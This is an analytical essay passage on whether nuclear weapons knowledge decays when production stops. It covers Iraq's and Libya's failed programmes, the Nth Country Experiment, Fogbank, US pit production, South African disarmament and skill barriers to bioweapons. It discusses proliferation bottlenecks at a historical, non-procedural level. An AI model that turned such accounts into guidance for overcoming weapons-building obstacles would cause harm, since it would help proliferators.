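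MacKenzie and Spinardi's figure of three years for the United States starts in 1942, when the government had already decided to try. Counting from the news of fission, the Americans needed about six and a half years, so the Soviet, British and French programmes, at four or five years each, look faster. This comparison overstates the latecomers' advantage, because they too had done some nuclear research before their programmes formally began. Still, knowing that a bomb is feasible plausibly saves a couple of years, and a hiatus would not remove that advantage.

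Knowing that a weapon can be built does not teach anyone how to build it. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare later builders to a child who has watched older siblings ride bicycles. The child knows that cycling is possible and is less likely to give up after a few falls, but still has to learn to ride.

Hymans (2012), in *Botching the Bomb*, found that nuclear weapons projects have become slower over time. This suggests that knowledge of earlier successes is not the main thing a country needs. All seven countries that launched a dedicated project before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that launched one after 1970, six failed, three succeeded after about 17 years on average, and Iran's project was unfinished when Hymans wrote. In a review of Hymans's book, Michael Chase notes that South Africa was the only quick success in the later group (McAllister, Chase and colleagues,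 2013, *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3*).

Hymans blames bad management for the slowdown. Most of the later projects were in states with weak institutions, where politicians bullied or interfered with their scientists. Stricter international controls must also have played a part, though Hymans points out that they became a formidable obstacle only in the 1990s, at least twenty years after the slowdown began. Among the reviewers, Gaurav Kampani doubted that meddling leaders caused the failures, and Matthew Fuhrmann wanted more attention to other causes.

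Whichever explanation is right, knowing that a bomb is possible did not make up for the weaknesses of these programmes. But their record is little guide to how quickly a former nuclear power could rearm. The United States, Britain or France could presumably organise a large technical project even if everyone who had worked on the last one was dead. Chase draws a similar lesson from Hymans's research, naming Japan and South Korea as examples of well-run states that could probably build a bomb fairly quickly.

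### Skills that other industries keep alive

The nuclear power industry would survive nuclear disarmament. Its staff learn the chemistry and metallurgy of nuclear materials, how to handle them safely, and how neutrons behave inside them. Reactor designers combine physical theory, experiments and computer models, much as weapons designers do. Explosives experts work in mining, metallurgy and anti-tank weapon design, and electronics engineers work almost everywhere. Some of the first bomb-makers came from such jobs. James Tuck had worked on armour-piercing charges in Britain before going to Los Alamos, and Khariton had studied conventional explosives during the war before leading the Soviet design effort.

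South African scientists learned skills abroad in peaceful nuclear technology that their country later used in a weapons programme. Carrigan writes that in the 1950s South Africa had scientists who understood the theory but did not know how to build or run any kind of nuclear programme. In the early 1960s its Atomic Energy Board sent students abroad for postgraduate training, and placed a few of them in foreign nuclear facilities through Atoms for Peace, the American scheme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Waldo Stumpf, a future head of the board, worked on a reactor programme in Germany. J. W. de Villiers, another future head, was among the laboratory heads who trained at Argonne. Dennis thinks that India and Israel also transferred some knowledge from civilian work to weapons.

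Carrigan concluded that governments were watching weapons scientists when they should have been watching foreign trainees. After the Cold War, the United States paid Russian weapons scientists to work on peaceful projects so that they would not sell their expertise abroad, but neither the US nor the Russian government looked closely at who was coming to Russia to learn. By 2003, Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists and engineers at its reactor sites. Carrigan wanted countries to give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, more information about foreign trainees.

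Ahmad Shariati, a physicist in Tehran, objected that such monitoring could not work. In *Constraining potential bomb builders*, Shariati (2008) pointed out that the need for gloves when assembling centrifuges had been tacit knowledge until Carrigan published it. Stopping the spread of such knowledge would therefore mean censoring books and journals too, and the censorship could hardly be limited to nuclear physics, since chemistry, biology and even number theory have dangerous uses. Even then, people who understood basic science could work out the rest, as the first builders did. In a reply under the same title, Carrigan (2008) denied having proposed a ban on knowledge and agreed that a determined state would find ways to acquire what it needed.

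In a longer version of the letter, Shariati (2008, *Comment on "Learning to build the bomb"*) defines K(T) as the probability that a country has the knowledge and technology for a nuclear weapon before time T. Shariati says that K obviously rises with T, because the world's general level of technology rises, and that it will become harder every day to keep K from approaching 1.

This would be a serious objection to uninvention, but the definition of K ignores forgetting. The probability that a country has had the know-how at some point before T can never fall as T increases, even if the country has since forgotten everything. To account for forgetting, K has to mean the probability that the country has the know-how at time T. Progress in civilian technology then raises K, while the loss of specialised skills lowers it. Shariati assumes that the effect of progress is larger. That may well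 be true of electronics and computing, but it is less obvious for skills that only weapons laboratories practise.

Some skills are concentrated in weapons work. MacKenzie and Spinardi report that the largest groups of experts in shaping explosions still seemed to be in the nuclear weapons laboratories, even though the technique has other uses. A pause in weapons work would break up those groups. Specialists recruited from several civilian industries would also have to learn how their parts of the job fit together. Still, the overlap between civilian and weapons skills limits uninvention, and removing it would mean giving up nuclear power as well as nuclear weapons, which many governments would find much harder to accept.

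### Iraq and the purchase of ready-made technology

A machine can replace a skill that people once had to learn from one another. Dennis cites the polymerase chain reaction, a technique for copying DNA. At first, each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands" who could make it work. Now a laboratory buys a machine and trains its staff to operate it. Particle accelerators have a similar history. In the 1930s, only people who had built a cyclotron, an early type of accelerator, could build another elsewhere. The physicist Merle Tuve therefore brought in a graduate from Berkeley, where the device was invented. Today manufacturers sell accelerators for industrial use.

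A country rebuilding its weapons could buy many things that might help. By the mid-1990s, anyone could buy a computer as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s, and companies sold software derived from the laboratories' programs.

Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War tested how much difference this makes, and inspectors later examined it in unusual detail. The programme had high priority and a large budget. Hymans puts the cost at $1 billion over ten years, while the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* reports estimates of $5 billion and later $10 billion. Iraqi scientists searched the published literature thoroughly and obtained computer programs relevant to weapons. They bought specialised furnaces, presses and high-speed measuring instruments from companies in Germany, the United States, Japan and several other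 countries. Foreign authorities intercepted some of the electrical equipment, but most of the purchases succeeded.

Yet by 1991 Iraq had neither a bomb nor a settled design for one. Its designers had produced at least five versions. The American weapons designer David Dorn judged them primitive, although each improved on the last. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the main weakness was a lack of skilled staff, which held back both the design work and uranium enrichment.

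The shortage was in particular specialities. The consultant Ahmed Hashim said after the war that Iraq had the largest technical and scientific base in the Middle East, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. But in Green Left's *Does Iraq have the bomb?*, the German centrifuge expert Bruno Stemmler estimated that Iraq had between five and fifteen very good centrifuge designers in 1988–89, and few technicians to support them. He thought the Iraqis would need five years of mechanical testing to get a centrifuge up to speed, and two more to make it work well with uranium. These are one man's estimates, reported by a small political newspaper, but they fit the other evidence that purchases could not fill the gap.

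Iraq also tried to revive a technology that its inventors had abandoned. During the Second World War, the United States separated uranium with large electromagnetic machines called calutrons, but it later stopped using them to make bomb material. American and Russian experts did not expect anyone to return to such an outdated method. But the American government had declassified the documentation decades earlier, and Iraq built its own calutrons.

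This case is one of the closest to a real test of uninvention. Some forty years after the technology was abandoned, the records were good enough for Iraq to start again, though its production never reached the necessary scale. The test is imperfect because laboratories elsewhere had kept using similar machines to separate other substances, so the skill was never entirely lost.

Poor management makes it hard to say how much of the delay came from missing skills. In 1987 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, asked the head of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The scientist thought it would take two years but said one out of fear, and was told to do it in 45 days. The rotor cracked on its first run. In Hymans's view, years of such treatment left the staff so exhausted and divided that the programme had "crumbled from within" before the war, and it did not matter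 that American bombs mostly missed its buildings. Israel's destruction of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 had also forced the programme to switch from plutonium to uranium, which is harder to produce.

Braut-Hegghammer's *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016) also describes a chaotic programme, in which scientists spent days in meetings blaming one another. But she argues that it began to make progress after a reorganisation in the late 1980s, when Kamel ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign help and started buying equipment abroad. She thinks Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait. Cigar agrees in *Saddam Hussein's Nuclear Vision* that Iraq was apparently well on its way to getting them. *Hope Won't Stop Bomb*, a published reply to Hymans, objects more broadly that bad management might in theory ruin a dictatorship's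 nuclear programme but has not done so in practice.

Estimates disagree partly because the evidence is poor. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* reported in 1998 that estimates of the time Iraq still needed ran from months to three or four years. Inspectors lacked documents on this point, and Iraqi officials gave inconsistent answers. People have also meant different things by "getting the bomb". Before the war, American analysts thought that a crash programme might yield one crude device in less than a year, but that Iraq was five to ten years from being able to make more. Any estimate for the mid-1990s also depends on a guess about whether a demoralised team would have recovered.

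Even if Braut-Hegghammer is right, Iraq would have needed well over ten years to build a nuclear weapon, despite having modern equipment and half a century of published physics. Its purchases did not let it skip most of the work. But we can't infer from Iraq's troubles how long a well-managed team with the same equipment would have taken.

Libya did much worse. It bought everything the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had to sell, and inspectors later found much of it still in its packing crates. Braut-Hegghammer describes expensive laboratory equipment that broke and nobody could repair, and other equipment that staff left unopened for fear the unstable electricity supply would damage it. Libyan scientists spent the 1980s trying to make centrifuges and produced none that worked. The country had too few trained people to use what it bought, so even a complete set of machines brought it no closer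 to a bomb.

Other governments may not recognize the extent of a weapons program in time to respond, even when it involves buying on Iraq's scale. Some watchdogs noticed Kamel's purchases by the end of the 1980s. But in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the book on which his article draws, Hymans recalls that American intelligence had been unaware of more than half of Iraq's major nuclear weapons installations. Shortly before these were discovered, a senior IAEA official had praised Iraq's "exemplary" compliance with its treaty obligations.

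### Settling for a cruder weapon

Every well-documented programme since 1945 has treated its first bomb as a step towards a more advanced arsenal. Two members of the French programme said they wanted to measure how a nuclear explosion works, not merely cause one. Perhaps the long histories of these programmes show only how much skill an ambitious programme needs, and someone with modest aims and stolen material could manage with far less skill.

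Theodore Taylor, a former weapons designer at Los Alamos, made this claim famous in the 1970s. He wanted to warn the public that criminals or terrorists might steal nuclear material from the civilian power industry. He argued that anyone who obtained it could make a crude weapon with ordinary tools and published information, if they did not much care how powerful the explosion would be. The journalist John McPhee brought the argument to a wide audience. Edward Teller called it a myth that someone could secretly build a nuclear bomb in a garage.

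Taylor later co-wrote a more cautious analysis, which still concluded that a terrorist group with nuclear material could build a weapon. The group would need people who knew several fields thoroughly, including metallurgy, explosives and electronics. Although descriptions of the chemical and metalworking operations had been published, the work was unlikely to go smoothly without someone who had done it before, and might run into serious trouble even then. Taylor's revised position accepts much of what MacKenzie and Spinardi say about tacit knowledge, but they accept that nobody can rule out an easy route, because nobody is known to have tried one.

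Whether uninvention works depends a great deal on what the builders want the weapon for. A terrorist group might be satisfied with a weak and unpredictable explosion, but a state rearming in a crisis needs a weapon that it can deliver and that other governments believe will work. Delivery makes the design harder, as Iraq found. Early American bombs could be large because heavy bombers carried them, but the Iraqis probably had to make theirs small enough to fit on a missile. They considered a design that Western experts thought a fire or a minor knock might set off.

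### The Nth Country Experiment

Livermore's Nth Country Experiment, which ran from 1964 to 1967, is the nearest thing to a controlled test of how much an untrained designer can do. Three young physicists were asked to design a weapon that would give a small country real influence, and they designed a bomb from unclassified sources. The experiment was named after the Nth country problem, American analysts' term for their worry about how many more countries would test a bomb after France became the fourth.

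The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified American documents, has reconstructed how the project worked. The laboratory chose two recent PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use computers and unclassified technical help. A committee of laboratory staff supervised them but communicated only in writing, because a facial expression might have revealed whether they were on the right track. Nautilus reports that when they wanted an experiment done, they described it on paper, and weapons designers whose names they did not know worked out the result and sent it back.

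Livermore had allowed one year, but the physicists took three, working part-time and using only about three person-years in total. They chose the more complex of the two wartime types of bomb because it promised better weapons in the long run and they found it more interesting. They said they could have designed the simpler type much sooner. Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, remarked that a small country's government might care more about quick results than about interesting problems. The final design was ready by the end of 1966, and in April 1967 it went through a "hypothetical test", with no actual explosion.

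Opinions differ on whether the design would have worked. In *No Experience Necessary*, Stober (2003) concluded from the experiment that three newcomers could design a working atomic bomb. Dobson recalled that after their last briefing, the senior designer James Frank told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, was not persuaded that the three physicists' design would have worked as planned, and suspected that any explosion would have been fairly small. He found nobody else in the report who expected it to work. The government has blacked out the parts of the report that would settle the question, but in what remains, Eby and Germain write that more detailed calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' figures, and that the physicists' confidence in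 the weapon's power seemed unwarranted.

Documents that the National Security Archive later released somewhat strengthen the case that the experiment succeeded. Frank said it had when he introduced the official briefings, and a State Department announcement called the design workable, so the evidence is not limited to Dobson's memory of a conversation decades earlier. But neither document gives the calculations behind this conclusion. Frank and the reviewers could also both be right, since a weapon could explode with considerable force and still not perform as its designers predicted.

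Even with a successful design, a country would still have to build the bomb. The physicists assumed that their imaginary country had explosives plants, workshops and a laboratory for tests. An appendix estimated that the facilities for producing plutonium would cost about $60 million and need several hundred people to run them. The two surviving members of the team said their drawings were detailed enough for a machine shop to make the parts. No machine shop tried to make them, so nobody found out what the drawings had left out.

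The three were also not typical beginners. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they could not. The laboratory selected its researchers strictly, and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Frank also thought that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts about a bomb, but that most technical people would find it much harder to transfer understanding.

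The physicists pointed out two advantages they had over the wartime designers: they knew that a bomb could work, and they could read two decades of published research on explosives, shock waves and reactors. Both advantages would survive a long hiatus. But practising weapons designers also gave them a reliable answer whenever they proposed an experiment, and that third advantage would be lost. A team working two generations after the last bomb would have to carry out its own experiments, with nobody to tell it that it had made a mistake.

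### Biological weapons

Biological weapons need no rare material or huge factories. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that skill matters more for these weapons, and that how a programme organises its people matters as much as whom it employs. She and Kathleen Vogel, who studies security and technology, have both examined the Soviet anthrax programme. When the authorities moved production to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, the staff received written procedures from a military laboratory that had already made the weapon, but they still needed years of work and help from experienced specialists. Secrecy made the work harder by preventing people who had solved a problem from talking to those who had just encountered it.

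Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had plenty of money and several members with scientific training, but its attempts to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax in and around Tokyo in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. Its anthrax was a practically harmless strain used in animal vaccines. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the failure to a lack of relevant experience and to an organisation that rewarded loyalty and kept its members' work secret from one another. The sect had more success with chemical weapons, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed more than a dozen people.

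Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members of Aum for a 2011 report, agreed that the sect had lacked hands-on skill but were less reassured by this, because it had made many mistakes and still killed people with one of its weapons. They compared the risk from such groups to Russian roulette. Others doubt that the need for skill will last. Gautam Mukunda, Kenneth Oye and Scott Mohr argued in 2009 that synthetic biology, an effort to make the engineering of living things more routine, is deliberately intended to reduce the skill that its users need. Vogel answers this kind of argument by pointing to the first synthesis of poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, in 2002. That work depended on practical skills that the laboratory had built up over many years, although newspapers presented it as something that almost anyone could now do.

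That laboratory was doing ordinary virology. Most of the skills needed to make a biological weapon are also used in medicine and industry, so people would keep practising them, teaching them and building them into commercial equipment, no matter how long the weapons went unmade.

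## What happened to weapons knowledge when testing and production stopped

No major nuclear power has yet stopped working on nuclear weapons for two generations, so nobody has been able to fully test MacKenzie and Spinardi's thesis that weapons knowledge is lost when practice stops. The closest thing to a test began around 1990. The United States stopped making new warheads, conducted its last nuclear test in September 1992, and later had to remake several things it had stopped making. South Africa went further and dismantled its whole arsenal. The American case is only a partial test of the thesis because the weapons laboratories stayed open and the government kept spending billions of dollars a year on its weapons complex.

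### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had already stopped testing once, in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, and the Americans followed within weeks. During the pause, American designers relied more on their computer programs and, with no new test results to contradict the programs, came to trust them more. Later tests revealed serious errors.

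The best-known case is the W52, a warhead for the Army's Sergeant missile. During the moratorium, its designers replaced the chemical explosive with a safer one, and their calculations showed no problem. When they tested the modified warhead in 1963, it produced only a small fraction of the expected power.

A loss of people can't explain the errors, because the moratorium lasted less than three years, too short for a generation of designers to retire. The designers' judgement about when to trust a program had depended on tests that regularly proved them wrong. Without tests, that judgement got worse, and nobody could tell. A team that returned to weapons design after a long hiatus would run the same risk unless it was willing to test, though a single test was enough to expose the fault in the W52.

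### Stockpile stewardship

The halt that began in 1992 has lasted much longer. In June 1992 the government cancelled all orders for new nuclear weapons, and in September Congress ordered a moratorium on testing. The anthropologist Laura McNamara describes test racks rusting above the Nevada desert. In its defence legislation for 1994, Congress told the Department of Energy to look after the existing weapons without nuclear tests, and the department created the stockpile stewardship programme.

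Under this programme, scientists simulate explosions on supercomputers and compare the results with laboratory experiments and data from old tests. Technicians take sample weapons apart to look for signs of ageing, a process the laboratories call surveillance. Since 1996, factories have replaced worn parts so that a weapon can serve for another 20 to 30 years. The secretaries of defence and energy must certify every year that the weapons are safe and reliable. Ritchie notes that the programme was also a response to fears that weapons scientists would lose their skills, and that President Clinton promised to keep the basic ability to test again.

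The old habit of trusting calculations persisted. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the weapons complex for the Energy Department, refurbished the B61 bomb in the 2000s. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that NNSA had assumed computer modelling would be enough to design a component properly and that a physical test would then succeed. NNSA's schedule left no time for a failed test. Some of the tests, which did not involve nuclear explosions, failed. Outside reviewers recommended a delay, but NNSA went ahead with full production.

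The laboratories have also tried to codify what their staff know. *Transforming learning* (Gibson, 2026) reports that a small team at Los Alamos has recorded more than 100 videos of experts, many of them close to retirement, over eight years. New designers can take a three-year course of up to 20 hours a week, and about 4,000 employees have taken a shorter introduction to nuclear weapons. The laboratory also gives new staff on its latest warhead project an organised set of documents, which it estimates saves each of them 55 hours of searching.

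These measures came too late for some of the knowledge. Ron Cosimi, a retired director of nuclear tests, told Gibson that test staff had been too busy to write things down. Knowledge "went from one brain to another, and now a lot of it is gone". The Los Alamos physicist Leslie Sherrill says a weapons designer still needs five to ten years to become truly productive. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees gave almost the same figures a generation earlier, so better computers and more complete archives have apparently not shortened the apprenticeship. But apprenticeships continue, and IGCC's *John Scott of Los Alamos National Laboratory Weighs In* reports that the laboratory's weapon design division has a staff of 220.

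### How the laboratories' knowledge changed

Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, has re-examined the uninvention argument in light of what happened there after the Cold War. MacKenzie and Spinardi concentrated on a few dozen designers. In Sims's account, the knowledge needed to make a nuclear weapon is spread across many kinds of specialist, and no small group has all of it. The specialists also need what Sims calls "transactional" knowledge to coordinate their work. For instance, a designer has to know how precisely a machinist can make a part, and the machinist has to know whom to ask when a part comes out slightly wrong.

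Sims found that designers and engineers partly lost this skill when they stopped developing new weapons together, and that they relearned how to work with one another when a new project reunited them. Meanwhile, surveillance created new expertise. During the Cold War, a new warhead often replaced an old one before ageing mattered much. Once the government planned to keep its weapons indefinitely, specialists had to learn how each material in them deteriorates. Sims concludes that weapons knowledge changed rather than vanished.

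These findings count against the idea that knowledge simply fades once testing stops. They are less of a problem for MacKenzie and Spinardi's thesis, which is about a complete halt. Designers and engineers could relearn how to cooperate because the laboratory still employed both groups. Sims accepts that the outcome could be different if the whole weapons complex closed. The new expertise is also mostly about existing weapons, and much of it would be of little use to someone building one from scratch.

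The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who did fieldwork at Livermore, is more pessimistic. His *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns* (2005) distinguishes three generations of American weapons scientists. The founders invented the field and had to teach themselves. Their successors learned it as apprentices in a large organisation that regularly tested its designs. The third generation arrived around the end of testing and has had to learn from simulations, archives and ageing colleagues. Gusterson thinks that more and more of the field's effort is going into the finer details of a few old designs.

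Sims and Gusterson could both be right, since an organisation can learn a lot about its old products while becoming worse at inventing new ones. Los Alamos is now designing the W93, a submarine warhead that Gibson calls the country's first new nuclear weapon in nearly 30 years. Dominic Simone, an engineer on the project, had never worked on weapons design before he joined the laboratory about two years earlier. If the W93's designers succeed, they will have shown that people who never saw a nuclear test can design a warhead with the help of decades of test data and some older colleagues.

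### The prospect of new tests

The laboratories may not have to manage without tests forever. In October 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered the military to start testing nuclear weapons on an equal basis with other countries. A few days later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. President Putin then asked his officials for proposals on preparing for Russian tests. North Korea is the only country known to have carried out a nuclear explosion since 1998. Coghlan (2026), in *Nuclear Watchdog Sues for Plutonium Pit Production “Special Study”*, still referred to an existing global moratorium in August 2026.

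Coghlan, who directs a campaign group critical of the weapons laboratories, argues that new warhead designs could push the United States back to testing, because nobody can be fully confident in a design that has never exploded. The laboratories are moving towards new designs. In *From Stewardship to Transformation* (2025), Budil, Mason and McGill, leaders of the three laboratories, wrote about going beyond stewardship to modernise the arsenal.

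Resuming tests would also mean recovering the skills that Cosimi says are largely gone. Ritchie uses the long moratorium to question whether any government can keep a disused weapons capability permanently ready. A government can pay to maintain a test site, but its staff can't keep practising tests without carrying them out. A new series of tests would teach many of those skills to a new generation, and the process of uninvention would in effect have to start over.

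### Fogbank

The best-documented American case of lost production knowledge concerns Fogbank, the code name for a material whose composition is secret. Several types of warhead contain it, including the submarine-carried W76. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made Fogbank in the 1980s, but production ended in the early 1990s, and the plant then dismantled all the equipment except a small pilot line. In 2000, NNSA started a programme to refurbish the W76 and needed to make more Fogbank.

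GAO found that by then NNSA no longer knew how to make the material. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who understood production had retired or left. NNSA recognised the risk and planned to build the new factory early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, practise on the pilot line in the meantime, and consider a substitute material that was easier to make.

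NNSA followed the plan badly. It ran the pilot line for about three years, then spent the money on other weapons. In 2004 it began paying for further work there, which showed that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality, but it did less of this work than planned. NNSA at first dropped the substitute for Fogbank, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The Navy also preferred Fogbank, which had been through nuclear tests. The new factory, the first Y-12 had built in 30 years, opened about a year late. In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems with the final batches. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year behind schedule.

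*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009), an article in a Los Alamos journal, explained what had gone wrong. One of the raw materials had originally contained an impurity, and Fogbank did not form properly without it. The modern process cleaned the material more thoroughly and removed the impurity. The original workers had not known that it mattered, so they left no instructions to keep it. Once the new team understood this, it could control the amount of the impurity.

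Better interviews with departing staff would probably not have prevented this problem, because nobody had ever known the crucial fact, even tacitly. The original workers had succeeded because their ingredients happened to be right, just as some of Collins's laser builders had succeeded without realising that their transformer mattered. A factory that keeps running can preserve such a condition by accident, as long as it keeps using the same ingredients and methods. After a break in production, newcomers may change one of them for good reasons and not know why the product fails. Fogbank also shows that a competent team can find such a fault through research, without anyone who already knows the answer.

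In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe and said it had only met the usual difficulties of starting up a complex process. It admitted that retirements had made the work harder, and said the new Fogbank was as good as the original, "if not better". The denial is hard to reconcile with the title of the Los Alamos article, which describes the knowledge as lost. NNSA may still have had the written recipe, but following it with modern ingredients did not produce usable Fogbank.

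According to Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile*, supporters of new warhead designs also used the loss of Fogbank to argue that the old weapons could not be maintained for ever. The group itself thought the government only had to give Fogbank some priority. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation likewise blamed the delay on bad management, not a lack of technical expertise. GAO's account supports both explanations, because missing knowledge created the problem and bad management left too little time to solve it before the warheads were due.

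GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, but only $22 million went to solving the production problems. Another $23 million paid for work on the substitute material, and $24 million kept the Pantex assembly plant in Texas ready while it waited for parts. NNSA was making usable Fogbank by the spring of 2008, roughly two years after the new factory opened, which was the time it had originally allowed for testing and perfecting the process. By this measure, a gap of ten to fifteen years in production led to about two years of relearning, plus the time needed to build a factory.

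NNSA had a similar problem with a plastic in the B61 bomb that nobody made any more. It spent $11 million on a replacement that would not hold its shape, then instead reused the original plastic from other B61 bombs that were being scrapped. The military also relaxed a requirement from the 1960s, after taking about four years to establish that the requirement was no longer needed. A country that had destroyed all its weapons would have no old bombs to take parts from.

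### Plutonium pits

Unlike the makers of Fogbank, who left few records, the makers of plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons, left many. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most of the pits in the American arsenal from 1952 until 1989, when production stopped after federal agents raided the plant over environmental violations. Hundreds of boxes of reports, notebooks and welding procedures went into a vault in Denver, where people nearly forgot about them.

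*Raiders of the lost archive* (Coggeshall, 2020) describes how Los Alamos recovered the Rocky Flats records. An engineer copied some of the reports around 2000, but the laboratory did not start moving the whole archive until 2019. A year later, staff could quickly find about a quarter of the technical reports electronically. Bob Putnam, a former head of pit manufacturing, compared restarting production from the archive to recreating the Sistine Chapel from drawings. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) says the detailed records help it make better decisions.

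Coggeshall also describes how the archive saved $2.5 million. Scientists were planning a set of experiments when former Rocky Flats employees remembered that the plant had already done them. Within 20 minutes, staff found 29 useful documents. The planners did not know to look for these records until their colleagues told them about the earlier work. If someone thinks to search, a good search system could find some of this earlier work after the last veterans have gone.

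Progress on the pits themselves has been slow. The Energy Department assigned pit production to Los Alamos in 1996, and in 2007 the laboratory produced the first pit for the arsenal since Rocky Flats closed. It made about thirty by 2011 and then stopped. In 2013 it suspended much of the work in its plutonium building over safety problems, after many of its specialists in preventing accidental chain reactions had left. The suspension lasted nearly four years in parts of the building, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *A near-disaster at a federal nuclear weapons laboratory takes a hidden toll*. Officials said privately that it had damaged the country's ability to make new pits. In October 2024, NNSA approved the first pit for a new warhead, the W87-1.

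The government wanted Los Alamos to make 30 pits a year by 2026, and a second plant, at Savannah River in South Carolina, to make another 50. In October 2026 NNSA set the expected cost of the second plant's main building at $23.5 billion, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). NNSA still has no complete schedule for its plutonium work, although auditors recommended one in 2020, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026).

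NNSA is now trying to speed up plutonium pit production. Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, accuse it of cutting corners on safety to solve a problem that does not exist. They cite a recent finding by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, that the plutonium in existing weapons is ageing slowly and still performs as it should.

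Counting from 1996, the United States took eleven years to make its first new pit for the arsenal, and after thirty years it still struggles to produce them in quantity. That is far longer than the whole Manhattan Project took, despite an excellent archive and some surviving staff. But little of the delay can be attributed to lost skill alone. The old pits still worked, so for much of this time the government had no urgent need for new ones. It also holds the work to safety standards that wartime Los Alamos did not have to meet. NNSA has trouble with construction generally. GAO reported in February 2026 that NNSA's major projects were $4.8 billion over budget and a combined 30 years behind schedule by June 2025. A government rebuilding its weapons in an emergency would probably accept more danger and spend more freely.

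Production can go well where the work has continued. In September 2026, NNSA (2026) announced that Y-12, the plant that had struggled with Fogbank, had finished a set of major components for a new version of the B61 bomb seven months early.

### South Africa's disarmament

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons itself and then given them all up. By 1989 it had six bombs and parts for a seventh, all of a simple type that used highly enriched uranium. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme soon after he took office that year. Technicians had taken the bombs apart by mid-1991, when the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a state without nuclear weapons. De Klerk first told the public about the bombs in March 1993.

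Before the announcement, officials destroyed the design drawings and most of the programme's other technical records. They kept accounts of the nuclear material, which international inspectors needed to check that none was missing. MacKenzie and Spinardi expect only tacit knowledge to be lost over time, but destroying the records removed much of the explicit knowledge as well. Destroying records makes it harder for a disarming country to rebuild its weapons, but it also makes it harder for others to confirm that nothing is left. In this case, inspectors had to rely more on interviews to reconstruct what the programme had done.

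The staff of South Africa's nuclear weapons programme still had their knowledge after it closed. The programme had employed perhaps a few hundred people at any one time, and most had to find other work. In 1994 a group of former employees threatened to reveal secrets unless they received more compensation, and their old employer went to court to stop them. A decade later, at a factory south of Johannesburg, South African police found equipment made for A. Q. Khan's network and intended for Libya's centrifuge programme. Some of the people involved had earlier worked for South Africa's enrichment programme or supplied it. Closing a weapons programme can therefore spread know-how to other countries before it disappears at home.

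South Africa also kept its highly enriched uranium, which it has used in a research reactor and to make medical isotopes. It still has nuclear engineers and a nuclear power station. It could probably rebuild a bomb much faster than it built the first one, even without the original designers, because it already has the material and the design is so simple. Nobody knows how long it would take, because no South African government has tried.

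### Dismantling a whole system

These cases suggest that losing skills is only part of what makes disarmament hard to reverse. Ritchie treats a nuclear weapons complex as a system that people must constantly work to hold together. It consists of materials, skills, institutions and the meanings people attach to the weapons, such as the belief that they keep a country safe. Disarmament becomes harder to reverse as the links between these elements break, and especially as the elements themselves decay.

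Ritchie borrows Zahar Koretsky's distinction between "weak" and "strong" decline. In weak decline, people stop making or using a technology but still have everything they would need to start again. In strong decline, they have destroyed the equipment or lost the people with the skills, and starting again is very hard. Ritchie thinks the American complex was in weak decline in the 1990s and could have moved towards strong decline if the government had not intervened. The table uses Ritchie's four elements to compare the American complex with South Africa's.

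| Element | United States in the 1990s | South Africa after 1989 |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Rocky Flats had closed, and Y-12 stopped processing uranium in 1994 for several years | The bombs were dismantled, but the enriched uranium remained |
| Skills | Testing ended, and the laboratories struggled to recruit and keep experts | The staff dispersed into other work |
| Institutions | Nuclear weapons had fewer senior officials and offered poorer military careers | The weapons programme closed, and international inspections began |
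| Meanings | The Soviet threat, the main reason for the arsenal, had gone | The government came to see the bombs as an obstacle to better foreign relations |

The US government had not decided to disarm, and Ritchie describes the decline as a gradual process that nobody fully planned, though critics called it "erosion by design". Congress was alarmed and ordered several studies of how to keep nuclear expertise. Stewardship and new investment then stopped most of the decline. This supports Ritchie's view that a weapons complex does not last by itself, but it also shows that a government that still wants nuclear weapons can stop the decline once it notices. South Africa's government no longer wanted them, so it had no reason to train successors to its bomb-makers.

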